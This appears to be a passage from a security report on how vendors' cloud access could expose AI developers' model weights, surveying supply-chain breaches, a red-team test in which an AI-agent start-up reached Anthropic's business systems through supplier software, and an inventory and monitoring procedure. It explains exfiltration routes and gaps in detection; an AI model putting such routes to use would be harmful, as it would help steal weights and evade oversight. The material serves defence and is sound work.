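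The American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said more bluntly in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)*, dated 22 May 2025, that the secrets gave the intruders unauthorised access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. This was three months after Microsoft's first warning. Nobody has published when the intruders first got in, so the total time between the break-in and the advisory is unknown.

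Commvault repeatedly assured customers that nobody had gained unauthorised access to the backup data it stores. Even if that is true, it leaves out most of the risk, because the secrets gave access to the customers' live environments, which Commvault doesn't store. Klue similarly said it had no evidence of any effect on customer content inside its own platform, but intruders had been copying records from its customers' Salesforce accounts. An AI developer that receives such a notice still needs to ask which credentials the vendor held and what they gave access to.

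Customers had few ways to protect themselves. CISA recommended limiting the network addresses from which Commvault's application could sign in, but this works only for applications registered to a single customer and requires an additional paid licence. CISA also recommended replacing the application's secrets, but only a limited number of customers controlled them.

CISA believed the activity might be part of a larger campaign against various software companies' cloud applications that had "default configurations and elevated permissions". Wiz found the same two weaknesses in vendor roles on AWS.

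### State-linked groups that go through suppliers

In 2025, two security teams described state-linked groups using this route. Microsoft's *Silk Typhoon targeting IT supply chain*, published in March, described a Chinese espionage group that had been stealing long-lived stored keys and other credentials since late 2024. The group took them from companies that sell cloud applications, cloud data management and software that protects administrators' passwords, then used them to enter the systems of those companies' customers. Commvault hasn't named the group that attacked it, and Microsoft's report doesn't establish whether it was the same one.

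In August, CrowdStrike's *MURKY PANDA: A Trusted-Relationship Threat in the Cloud* described a China-linked group the company calls Murky Panda. In one case, the group broke into a software company's cloud environment, obtained the secret for that company's application, signed in to its customers' environments as the application and read e-mail.

The other case is the nearest published equivalent of a breach through a vendor role. Murky Panda broke into a reseller of Microsoft's cloud services whose customers had given it delegated administrator rights to manage their environments. These rights made some of the reseller's users administrators in every customer's environment, and the group took control of one such user to enter a customer's environment. It didn't need to steal the customer's keys or tokens, because the customer's settings already trusted an outside company's identities. A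 role's trust policy creates the same relationship on AWS. However, the reseller's rights were far broader than read access, and CrowdStrike considered such compromises rare. It also thought organisations watch for them less than for more common forms of intrusion.

The groups that attacked Klue and Anodot wanted data they could use for extortion, and sales records serve that purpose well. State-linked groups have more reason to want model weights, and these two reports show that such groups already know how to reach one company through another.

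### Data warehouses and storage at Anodot

Anodot sells software that looks for unusual patterns in business data. It connects to customers' data sources, including Snowflake, S3 and Kinesis, an AWS service for streaming data. Of the four breached vendors, Anodot is the most similar to the data platforms and monitoring products that an AI developer might connect to its own accounts.

On 4 April 2026, Anodot reported that its connectors to all three services were down, according to *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026). Three days later, the news site BleepingComputer reported that intruders were using authentication tokens from Anodot to read data belonging to more than a dozen companies. The intruders tried the tokens on numerous cloud storage and software services, but most of the thefts were from Snowflake, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake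 Customers* (RH-ISAC, 2026), a summary by the retail and hospitality industry's group for sharing security information. Snowflake confirmed unusual activity linked to one outside product at a small number of its customers, and said nobody had broken into its own systems.

The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. It named the video game company Rockstar Games on its leak site on 11 April and released part of the data after a deadline passed.

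Vimeo, a video hosting company and Anodot customer, confirmed in late April that the intruder had reached databases containing technical information, video titles and some customers' e-mail addresses. The exposed data did not include videos, login details or payment card data, according to The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach* (2026). ShinyHunters later published hundreds of gigabytes of the data, in which Have I Been Pwned counted 119,000 different e-mail addresses (*Vimeo Data Breach*).

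Anodot didn't respond to The Record's questions, and it remains unclear how the intruders first got into the company or when they began. The outage on 4 April may have resulted from the breach or been part of Anodot's response to it, and the thefts could have started earlier.

The Anodot case differs from an earlier wave of thefts from Snowflake customers. In 2024, attackers entered the databases of up to 165 Snowflake customers. SANS explains that they used the customers' own login details, which malware had often stolen from people's computers. Cardiet notes that none of the targeted accounts required a second form of identification at login. Requiring one would have stopped many of those attacks, but not the ones through Anodot, whose software connected with tokens.

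Cardiet also writes that only a vendor can replace its tokens, which overstates how much customers depend on the vendor. A customer may not be able to issue Anodot a new token, but Vimeo disabled all of Anodot's credentials once it knew about the breach, and FINRA told brokerage firms to revoke the tokens they had given Klue. Customers could cut off the vendor's access, but they did so late because they didn't know they needed to.

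### Cases by kind of credential

The table leaves out the 2024 Snowflake thefts, because no vendor breach caused them.

| Case | Credential abused | What the intruder reached | How the breach came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Login tokens | Salesforce records, including AWS keys and passwords, and a few mailboxes | Salesloft's notice on day 12, then Google's warning on day 18 |
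| Klue, June 2026 | Login tokens, which the intruder collected with a stored key to Klue's code | Salesforce records, and some data in other services | Salesforce alerted Klue the next day |
| Anodot, April 2026 | Authentication tokens of an unspecified kind | Mostly data in Snowflake | News reports three days after the connectors failed |
| Commvault, found February 2025 | Application secrets | Microsoft 365 environments of a small number of customers | Microsoft alerted Commvault |
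| Silk Typhoon, from late 2024 | Stored keys and other credentials | Customers of several kinds of software company | Microsoft's own investigation |
| Murky Panda, reported August 2025 | An application secret in one case and delegated administrator rights in another | Mostly e-mail | CrowdStrike's own investigation |

None of these cases is known to have involved a cross-account role on AWS. Only the Anodot case is uncertain, because Anodot's S3 connector could have used a role, a stored key or both, and the published accounts mention only "tokens". Those accounts also don't establish that the intruders read any customer's S3 files.

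Four breached vendors are too few to show that intruders avoid roles. If a quarter of all vendor breaches involved a role, four breaches picked at random would still include none about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The four also aren't a random sample. In all of them, the intruders mainly went after sales records, office software or data warehouses, which are normally accessed with login tokens and application secrets. The list includes no monitoring, cost management or security scanning vendors, which rely on AWS roles.

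Roles may also be harder to exploit, because an intruder needs continuing control of an identity that the roles trust, whereas Klue's intruder needed only copies of the customers' tokens. But the added code ran inside Klue's own service, which would have had such an identity if customers had given Klue AWS roles instead. The intruder could then have used that identity until soon after Klue shut the service down.

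Roles would therefore have shortened the breach but not prevented it. The intruder had most of a day, long enough to copy a large model's weights.

None of the four breaches is known to have exposed model weights. The nearest public case is the Fireworks AI breach of October 2026, in which intruders reached some customers' incomplete weights through a hosting provider. That case shows that weights can leak through a chain of suppliers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has taken them through a vendor's read-only role, because a company that hosts machines has much more control over them than a monitoring product does.

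### Who noticed, and how quickly

In most of these cases the first alarm came from the company running the system that held the data, not from the breached vendor or its customers. Microsoft alerted Commvault, Salesforce alerted Klue, and Snowflake saw unusual activity in its customers' accounts. These companies ran the systems, so they could compare many customers, which no single customer could do.

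An individual customer would have seen very little, because the tokens were real and belonged to a product the customer had approved. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes bulk theft from Salesforce that produced none of the usual warning signs at login, and reports that the intruder at Klue worked in the same way. After login, a sudden surge of requests from new network addresses and different software exposed the Klue intruder. Datadog also found bursts of requests that failed because the intruder asked for more data at a time than Salesforce allows.

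An AI developer has some advantage in detecting misuse of a vendor's access, because a cost management product that has never opened a file stands out if it suddenly reads two terabytes. Misuse would be harder to catch in a data platform or security scanner that reads large files every day. AWS may not notice either one as Salesforce noticed Klue, since the vendor's role would be reading only S3 files that the customer's settings allow it to read.

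Even the fastest response in these cases took roughly a day, which is good by the standards of breach reports. A day's delay means losing some or all of a set of sales records. Model weights are a single object of known size, and one complete copy is a total loss, so detection that takes a day does not protect them.

Attackers may also be getting faster. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. All four vendor breaches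 happened before this rise, but their slow parts were searches, such as finding a forgotten key that still worked or picking AWS credentials out of millions of sales records. An AI agent can do such searches cheaply, so vendors probably can no longer expect an old key to go unnoticed for four years, as Klue's apparently did.

### Breaches that never become public

Breach reports can't show how often vendors lose control of customers' credentials, because nobody publishes the number of vendors that hold such credentials or the number of breaches among them. Even in the well-documented Klue breach, the number of victims is uncertain. Eleven companies had confirmed losses by 25 June, and FINRA's alert refers to more than a dozen. An extortion group claimed 195, but it had a reason to exaggerate.

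These cases are also a skewed sample because of how they became public. ShinyHunters and the group that attacked Klue announced their victims to pressure them into paying. Someone who stole weights to use them would probably prefer that the developer never found out. The Commvault breach, which involved no extortion, became known only because Microsoft happened to be able to see the intruder. The absence of a public case in which someone stole weights through a vendor role is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened.

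A finding of "no evidence" depends on what the vendor was recording at the time. CrowdStrike found no sign that Klue's intruder had reached anything beyond the systems that handled customers' connections. Klue gave the investigators access to all its logs, but its list of improvements after the breach includes more detailed audit logs for its code and cloud systems, and central monitoring of logs it had previously kept separately, so the older logs were presumably less detailed. They didn't show when or how the intruder first obtained the key, so they can't rule out that someone else had used it in the four years before.

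## What is publicly known about AI developers' vendor access

AI developers publicly name some of their suppliers. In two recent incidents, outsiders obtained data from a leading developer or about its customers, once through software the developer had bought and once by breaking into a vendor. These disclosures and incidents show some of the kinds of companies that developers depend on and what a vendor with weak security can expose, but not which vendors hold roles in the accounts where a developer keeps its weights.

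### The suppliers that developers name

Most of the publicly known vendor names come from privacy documents. When a business uses an AI product, the developer handles personal data for that business and pays other companies, which contracts call subprocessors, to help. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers accept the subprocessors on Anthropic's list and agree to a procedure for adding more. Anthropic must hold each subprocessor to data protection terms substantially as strict as its own.

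Anthropic's list of subprocessors had 18 entries on 10 June 2026, according to StackPosture (2026), a website that tracks software companies' certifications and security incidents. *Anthropic subprocessors* (StackPosture, 2026) includes Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure for cloud infrastructure, Cloudflare for routing traffic, Stripe for billing, WorkOS for single sign-on and Intercom for user support. A version kept by ConductAtlas, which saves copies of companies' terms, also includes Nutun, a trust and safety contractor that may therefore see users' conversations that need a safety review. OpenAI's list from April 2025 includes Cloudflare and Microsoft for much the same jobs (OpenAI, 2025).

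A company belongs on such a list because it handles customers' personal data, which is a poor guide to whether it could read weights. A cost management vendor that sees only bills and an inventory of machines may handle no customer data, so the developer would have no reason to list it, even if its role had ReadOnlyAccess in every account. A payment company may be listed even though it can do its job without any role in the developer's cloud accounts.

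The three cloud providers on Anthropic's list run the machines and storage themselves, which doesn't require a vendor role. Anthropic confirms in *Where are your servers located?* that it processes customer data with several cloud providers. If a developer also keeps copies of its weights in more than one cloud, a review of its AWS roles would miss the service accounts and applications that give vendors access on Google Cloud and Azure.

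Suppliers sometimes reveal more than the developers do. Microsoft's articles about OpenAI describe which storage service OpenAI uses for its checkpoints and how often training runs save them. But the articles promote Microsoft's service and don't discuss which other companies can read the same storage.

Public records of incidents are incomplete too. On 10 June 2026, StackPosture listed no security incidents for Anthropic, but warned that this was no guarantee. Anthropic had known since April that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply staff to annotate and rate training material, had misused its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos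 Preview, among Anthropic's most capable at the time. The route stayed open for several weeks until Anthropic received an outside tip and contained the access within 90 minutes.

Nobody took weights in that incident. Someone with an API key can query a model but can't download it, so the contractors lost access when Anthropic closed the route.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026 the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outside researchers for finding flaws. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's now defunct cost-cutting office, had founded the start-up earlier that year. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26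 October.

The agents got in through flaws in other companies' software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the products were used for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum and told the suppliers about the flaws. It has not named the suppliers, for security reasons.

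Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as smaller than claimed. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports Anthropic saying that the researchers reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These contained business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

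Anthropic says that before the 12 hours, Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, Cathedral tried two routes into the same company, and the one through purchased software was much easier.

Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and businesses, so it benefits if the hole looks large, while Anthropic benefits if it looks small. The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story, says Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He described the risk from connected outside applications as general and hard to solve, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

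The published reports don't explain how the software connected to Anthropic's systems, so the case isn't known to involve a vendor role. The software may have used login tokens, employee accounts or something else. The agents exploited flaws in the products, and no report describes an intruder taking over a vendor's own cloud account, the first step in a theft through a vendor role. Nothing in the reported draft contradicts Anthropic's statement that the test couldn't reach the weights.

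That statement is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The weights may have been well separated from the business systems, so that no path existed. Or Cathedral may have stopped before finding a path, as researchers in such a programme should once they have shown the problem. The public can't tell which of these happened, though Anthropic presumably can.

Even without weights, the data could help someone trying to obtain them. Slack messages and meeting transcripts may mention where a team stores its checkpoints or who can open them, and staff sometimes paste passwords into messages, as customers did in the support cases stolen through Drift. No published account says that Cathedral found such a credential.

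An Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. It disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix, then turned it back on. A same-day response is quick for salary records but could come too late for model weights, which an intruder might copy through a vendor role in under half an hour. Anthropic may watch its weight stores far more closely than its human resources software.

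### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel sells analytics software that records how people use a website. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026), an academic study of the breach, reports that on 8 November 2025 Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages meant to trick people into giving up access. A day later Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset.

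Mixpanel sent OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, sixteen days after learning of the theft. The next day, OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), which said the data may have included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The data did not include conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI warned customers that criminals could use the information to write convincing fake messages.

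The first version of the notice listed only users of the API, OpenAI's service for software developers, as affected. On 19 December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the site. OpenAI says it had identified and notified all of them at the start, but the public notice was incomplete for more than three weeks.

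The attacker in the Mixpanel breach took data that Mixpanel already held, so the breach did not involve a vendor role either. OpenAI's website had sent Mixpanel the data, so the attacker did not need to enter OpenAI's cloud accounts, and OpenAI found no sign of effects outside Mixpanel's systems. A website analytics product would not normally hold model weights.

An experiment tracker might hold model weights if the developer uploads checkpoints to it. An attacker who exported the tracker's files would then obtain the weights, just as Mixpanel's attacker obtained e-mail addresses, and the developer might have to wait for the vendor to determine what was taken. If the vendor instead read the files through a role in the developer's AWS account, the developer could at least check its own logs.

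OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its security requirements for all of them. It has not published the new requirements, so it's unclear whether they cover what a vendor's role can read. The change suggests OpenAI thought its earlier reviews had not gone far enough.

Chen and Anwar use the incident to develop the idea of transitive trust, in which a customer who trusts a company also trusts that company's vendors without choosing to. They argue that a company's security work should extend wherever its data and trust go, beyond the systems it owns. Their study relies on public documents about one incident and gives no technical cause, so it can't show how common such failures are. The idea still applies readily to a role's trust policy, which is a written record of such trust.

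### What security standards ask about vendors

Chen and Anwar also summarise general standards that a company might follow. Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, from the American standards agency NIST, treats supplier security as part of how a company is run and links it to policy, accountability and the company's other risks. NIST's separate guidance on suppliers applies this to the whole life of a product or service. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing a company's security, includes supplier relationships and risk assessment.

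Anthropic is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, according to StackPosture. An auditor checking a company against the standard may well look at vendor roles, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether the auditor did, or whether any role could open a file of model weights.

Chen and Anwar doubt that the usual checks on vendors are enough. A company can't easily see how well a vendor trains its staff or how quickly it fixes flaws, when it signs the contract or afterwards. Certificates describe a vendor's security at a single point in time, companies rarely use their right to audit, and vendors fill in security questionnaires about themselves. A vendor also has some incentive to spend too little on security, because much of the damage from a breach falls on its customers.

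This argument is strong for the likelihood of a breach, which a developer can only estimate, but much weaker for the damage a breach could do through a vendor role. The developer can check the role, its permissions and the encryption keys at any time without asking the vendor, because they are in the developer's own account.

Guidance for AI developers doesn't make clear who counts as having access. For example, Google DeepMind's rule is that only people who need model weights should have access to them. A security team that read this strictly would not allow a vendor standing access, but another might apply it only to employees and never look at the vendor roles. Any rule that limits access to weights has the same ambiguity, whether it comes from a developer's own safety framework, a research institute such as RAND or a regulator.

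The internal-control standards that the White House says are due by 31 January 2027 could call for each developer to list the outside companies whose accounts can take on a role that can read and decrypt model weights. A developer could compile the list from its own settings, and an auditor could check it without learning anything about the models.

### How far the general figures apply to AI developers

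Nobody appears to have published a count of vendor roles at AI developers. The nearest evidence is from Datadog, Tenable and Wiz, whose measurements are not specific to AI developers. Datadog, for example, found that 10% of vendor integrations could read all the data in an account or take over the account.

These figures are probably relevant to AI developers. Developers can buy the same products as other companies and set them up from the same templates, and Wiz found that most customers of two vendors it examined had kept the default permissions. Cathedral's test shows that a leading developer depends on ordinary business software and can have trouble securing it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had criticised the company for this reliance on conventional commercial software, according to 凤凰网. Fast-growing developers also have to connect many new accounts and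 products quickly, which is when people are most tempted to accept a broad policy and plan to narrow it later.

Other evidence suggests that the leading developers are safer than the average company. A large developer knows that its weights are valuable and can afford specialists to protect them. Anthropic's own software apparently withstood several days of attempts by Cathedral, and Microsoft reports that OpenAI limits access to its storage by role and encrypts the data twice. Some developers also build tools that other companies buy. OpenAI has in-house storage systems, and a developer that writes its own monitoring software needs no outside monitoring vendor. All of this is weak evidence about a small firm that adapts open models and has one engineer looking after its cloud accounts. The general figures probably fit that firm better.

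The table shows how the chance that at least one vendor role in the account that holds the weights is overprivileged, by Datadog's definition, rises with the number of roles and the share that are overprivileged. The 10% column uses Datadog's figure for that share, and the 3% and 20% columns are guesses for a careful developer and a careless one. The calculation assumes the roles are independent.

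| Vendor roles in the account | 3% of roles overprivileged | 10% of roles overprivileged | 20% of roles overprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 27% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 89% |

A careless developer with one vendor role in the account is slightly better off than a careful one with ten. The chance of a theft is lower than these percentages, because someone would also have to breach the right vendor, and that vendor's role would have to be able to decrypt the weights.

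Outsiders don't know how many vendor roles any leading developer has or what share of them are too broad. Developers have some reason to keep this private, because an intruder could use a published list of vendors with access to choose which companies to attack. A developer could avoid that risk by publishing only the number of outside companies that can read its weights. Datadog, Tenable and Wiz could also report on AI developers as a separate group, if they have enough of these customers to keep each one anonymous.

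## How a developer can inventory the vendors its accounts trust

A developer can use mostly its own cloud settings and logs to work out which vendors could read its model weights. No single AWS tool shows this, so a security team has to combine several records and know what each one leaves out.

The inventory needs one row for each way a vendor can get in, such as a role in one account, a key or a shared bucket. A vendor with a role in each of ten accounts gets ten rows, because one role may be able to read model weights while the other nine can read nothing valuable.

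### Finding the ways in

1. List every cloud account. An AWS organisation can list its own members, but some accounts may be outside it, such as one a researcher opened with a company card or one that came with an acquisition. Bills and expense claims help to find these.
2. List every weight store, including the disks of machines that serve models, shared file systems, container images and experiment trackers.
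3. Extract every trust policy that names an outside account or an outside identity provider.
4. Do the same for the policies on buckets, encryption keys and secrets, and for the sharing settings of disk snapshots.
5. Match the outside account numbers to companies, and trace any number that remains.
6. Add access that these policies don't show, such as keys handed to vendors, data warehouse tokens and applications approved on other clouds.
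7. Fill in the details of each row and rank the rows.

IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for checking who can reach a customer's resources, does much of steps 3 and 4. The team chooses which accounts to treat as trusted, normally the whole organisation. According to AWS, the tool then reports every supported resource that a policy shares with anyone else, including users who sign in through an outside identity provider. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists 15 types that this search covers, among them roles, buckets, keys, secrets, disk snapshots, container image stores and shared file systems. The search for outside access is free, according to *IAM Access Analyzer findings*.

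For most resources, the tool covers only the AWS region (a group of data centres) where it is turned on, so the team has to turn it on in every region the developer uses. The same role will then appear several times, because roles don't belong to one region.

Access Analyzer can also fail on the keys a developer restricts most tightly. If a key policy names only a few roles, the tool may be unable to read the key's settings, and it then reports an error instead of a finding. A team that ignores these errors could miss an outsider who can use the key. The developer can avoid the errors by letting Access Analyzer read the key's settings, without letting it decrypt anything.

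A team can also extract the trust policies itself. *Tackling Third-Party Risks in your AWS Environment* (Farris, 2023) describes a database query that collects the account numbers in every trust policy and removes the organisation's own. The query returns only AWS accounts, so it misses vendors that connect by federation, as Microsoft's Defender for Cloud does.

AWS doesn't publish the names of account owners. *Known AWS Accounts*, a public list to which anyone can propose additions, matches many account numbers to vendors. With few exceptions, each entry has to cite a public document that connects the number to the vendor. This makes a match fairly trustworthy but leaves out vendors that don't publish their numbers. In an example by Farris, a different public list identified only one of five outside accounts, and one of the four it missed belonged to AWS's own marketplace.

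The team has to trace the remaining account numbers by hand. Vendors often print their account number in their set-up instructions, and the engineer who created the role may remember why. The role's name can suggest who uses it but doesn't prove it, since an engineer can call any role "monitoring". Some numbers will belong to contractors, former subsidiaries or employees' personal accounts, and the inventory should include them too. If nobody can explain a number, an unknown outsider has standing access, and the team should deal with that access before finishing the inventory.

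### Access that trust policies don't show

A long-lived key belongs to an IAM user in the developer's own account, so the settings don't show whether a vendor holds it. AWS can produce a report of every user in an account, with the age and last use of each key. Users named after products and keys used only from outside the company's networks are the most likely to belong to vendors. There may be many keys to check. Datadog found that 60% of AWS users with active keys had a key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials that had gone unused for more than 90 days.

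Data warehouses have their own users and tokens. The intruders who used Anodot's tokens took most of their data from Snowflake, and a review of AWS roles would not have shown that access. The warehouse's administrator can list its tokens and outside connections. The team also needs to know which buckets the warehouse can read, because a vendor with access to the warehouse may be able to read them too.

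On Azure, the team needs a list of applications that other companies registered and someone at the developer approved, with each one's permissions. On Google Cloud, it needs the permissions granted to outsiders' service accounts, and any keys to the developer's own service accounts. Evans points out that a single vendor connection may consist of an identity provider, a service account and the trust between them. The connection's row in the inventory should list all the parts, so that whoever ends the connection removes them all.

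Experiment trackers often have no access to the developer's accounts, so the team has to search training scripts for a tracker's address or key. It should also record vendors whose programs run on machines that hold weights. No access policy names these vendors, but their programs may be able to read whatever the machine can read. Ready-made machine images carry a similar risk, and Farris includes their owners in the search because any AWS customer can publish one.

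The team can check the inventory against purchasing records. If the developer pays a vendor that isn't in the inventory, the team may have missed a connection. If a listed vendor has no invoice, it may have supplied a free trial, or its contract may have ended.

### What to record and where to find it

| Field | Source | What the source misses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Tags on the role, set-up tickets, CloudTrail's record of who created it | Owners who have left, and roles older than the logs |
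| Contract status | Purchasing records | Free trials and purchases on company cards |
| Who can take on the role | Trust policy | Which people at the vendor control the trusted identity |
| External ID | Trust policy | Whether the vendor lets its customers change the ID |
| Last use | The role's last-used date | Use more than 400 days ago |
| Access to weights in S3 | Access Analyzer's internal findings | Weights kept anywhere else |
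| Permission to decrypt | Key policies, grants and the role's permissions | Later changes to any of them |
| Access to secrets | The role's permissions | Passwords that someone left in a log or setting |
| Files it has opened | CloudTrail's data events | Everything before the developer turned them on |

The trust policy also shows whether the customer trusts the vendor's whole account or only one role in it. FireMon restricts its connections to specific roles, so a customer can reasonably ask other vendors to do the same.

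A blank last-used date doesn't prove that nobody ever used the role, because AWS reports activity only for the past 400 days, according to its *RoleLastUsed*. AWS also keeps a date for each service that a role has tried to reach. According to AWS, this date includes refused attempts, and the more detailed dates for individual actions leave out reads of file contents. A cost management role that lists buckets every night will therefore show recent S3 use whether or not it has ever opened a file.

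Effective access to the weights is the most important field in the inventory, and it used to be the hardest to fill in. In June 2025, AWS added a search to Access Analyzer for identities inside the organisation that can reach a chosen resource (AWS, 2025). The tool checks the chosen resources daily and, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, considers the role's policies, the bucket's policy and organisation-wide limits together. AWS charges for each resource it monitors, so a developer that keeps its finished weights in a few buckets would pay for only those few.

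Because a vendor role counts as internal, the vendor's access is split between two searches. The external search may show that a vendor's account can take on a role, and the internal search may show that the same role can read the bucket holding the weights. Someone has to match the two sets of results by role name to see that the vendor can read the weights.

The internal search covers S3 buckets and some databases, but not disk snapshots, container images, shared file systems or encryption keys. It also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles, a limit that a large developer might exceed if it creates roles automatically. The team has to check the rest by reading the role's permissions. For disks, Datadog looks for roles with permission to find snapshots and either share them with another account or read their contents directly.

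A developer needs to check separately which vendor roles can decrypt data, even if it uses customer-managed keys. Tenable's *Keep Your IAM Users Close, Keep Your Third Parties Even Closer* describes a vendor's set-up template that gave the vendor's role permission to decrypt with any key. Another vendor's policy let it create grants, which are separate permissions to use a key, for any key in the account. A key's own policy may block such a role, but the default policy would not.

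If the policies are too complicated to understand by reading, the team can test them. It can make a temporary copy of the role that only the team can use, then try to open a harmless file stored in the same bucket and encrypted with the same key. The result can be wrong if the bucket or key policy names the original role, because the copy has a different name. The team should delete the copy afterwards.

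### An invented example

Suppose a developer has finished its inventory and found eight vendor roles. The developer, vendors and roles are all invented. The team puts each role in the highest of these groups that fits:

- roles that can read and decrypt weights, with the most valuable weights at the top
- roles that can read secrets, with secrets that might lead to weights at the top
- roles that nobody has used for 90 days
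- all other roles

| Rank | Vendor role and account | External ID | Last used | Reaches weights? | Reaches secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost tool, training account | Correct | Today | Yes, all finished models | Yes, in Parameter Store |
| 2 | Backup product on trial, serving account | Correct | Not in the past 400 days | Yes, one finished model, through disk snapshots | No |
| 3 | Data platform, research account | Correct | Today | Yes, checkpoints in a connected bucket | No |
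| 4 | Log monitoring, training account | Correct | Today | No | Yes, a training system's password in a log |
| 5 | Performance monitoring, test account | Missing | Yesterday | No | Yes, test passwords |
| 6 | Former security scanner, test account | Correct | 7 months ago | No | No |
| 7 | Security scanner, archive account | Correct | Today | No, because it can't decrypt them | No |
| 8 | Compliance tool, test account | Missing | Today | No | No |

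The cost tool ranks worst because its role has ReadOnlyAccess in an account where the weights have only default encryption. An intruder who controlled the vendor's software could therefore copy every finished model. The tool's external ID is random, unique and required by the trust policy, but it would not stop such an intruder.

If the team had sorted the roles by missing external IDs, it would have started with the performance monitoring and compliance tools and found nothing wrong with the three roles that can read weights. The two missing IDs still matter, because another customer of either vendor might be able to see information about the test account. But the IDs are quick to add, and neither role gives access to anything highly sensitive.

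The scanner has permission to open every file in the archive account, so a search of permissions policies alone would place it beside the cost tool. It ranks seventh because the weights are encrypted with a customer-managed key that only two of the developer's own roles can use. Its row in the inventory should name that key, because a change to the key's policy could move the scanner to the top.

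The team can do the work in a slightly different order from the ranking. It can delete the backup product's role today because nobody uses the product, while narrowing the cost tool's access may require talking to the vendor. The team should also group the rows by vendor, because an intruder at the cost tool's vendor would gain every role that trusts that vendor, and a password the intruder read in the test account might also work in the training account.

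Forgotten trials like that of the backup product are probably common. Tenable says they happen "quite a bit" and suggests looking into any vendor role unused for 90 days. The owner should confirm that the role is no longer needed before anyone deletes it, since a disaster recovery product might do nothing for a year and still be wanted.

### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory goes out of date when an engineer connects a new product. Tenable recommends sending Access Analyzer's findings to EventBridge, an AWS service that can raise an alert when a chosen event occurs. The team then learns of any new role that trusts an outsider, usually within about 30 minutes of its creation. In rare cases Access Analyzer doesn't detect the change until its next regular scan, up to 24 hours later.

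An Access Analyzer finding stays active until someone archives it or removes the access. If the team archives a finding only after recording the vendor in the inventory, every active finding is for a vendor that nobody has reviewed. Access Analyzer reports a resource again if its sharing changes, but it considers only certain policy conditions, so it is safer to also run a scheduled check that each trust policy still requires the external ID.

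These alerts don't cover a role that gains access because another team shares a bucket or because AWS expands a managed policy. The daily internal search should catch both cases if the weights bucket is among the resources it monitors. Every new weight store has to be added to those resources, which is easiest when a training team creates the bucket.

Access Analyzer also has a paid search for roles and permissions that have gone unused for longer than a period the customer sets. The purchasing department can tell the security team when a contract ends, so that removing the vendor's role becomes part of closing the contract.

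### Noticing unusual activity

Vendor software tends to do the same few things every day, so unusual behaviour stands out more than it would for an employee. RunReveal's *Monitoring your third party SaaS at the speed of MCP* gives an example from 2025. RunReveal, which sells software for searching security logs, had given a role in its AWS account to the compliance company Vanta. It asked an AI model connected to its logs to summarise what the role had done over 30 days, which took about a minute. The model then wrote alerts for three kinds of event:

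- the role changes users, roles or permissions
- the role tries to take on a different role, or an unexpected identity tries to take on Vanta's
- the role's requests come from a new network address or unfamiliar software

Nobody had asked for the third alert, which the model based on Vanta always connecting from one address. RunReveal found documents suggesting that the rule was good.

None of the three alerts would catch an intruder who controlled Vanta's own software and began opening files, because those requests would come from the usual address through the usual role and change nothing. A developer that wants to protect weights needs another alert for when a role that normally reads only descriptions opens a file. One file should be enough to trigger it, since the cost tool in the example has no reason to open weight files.

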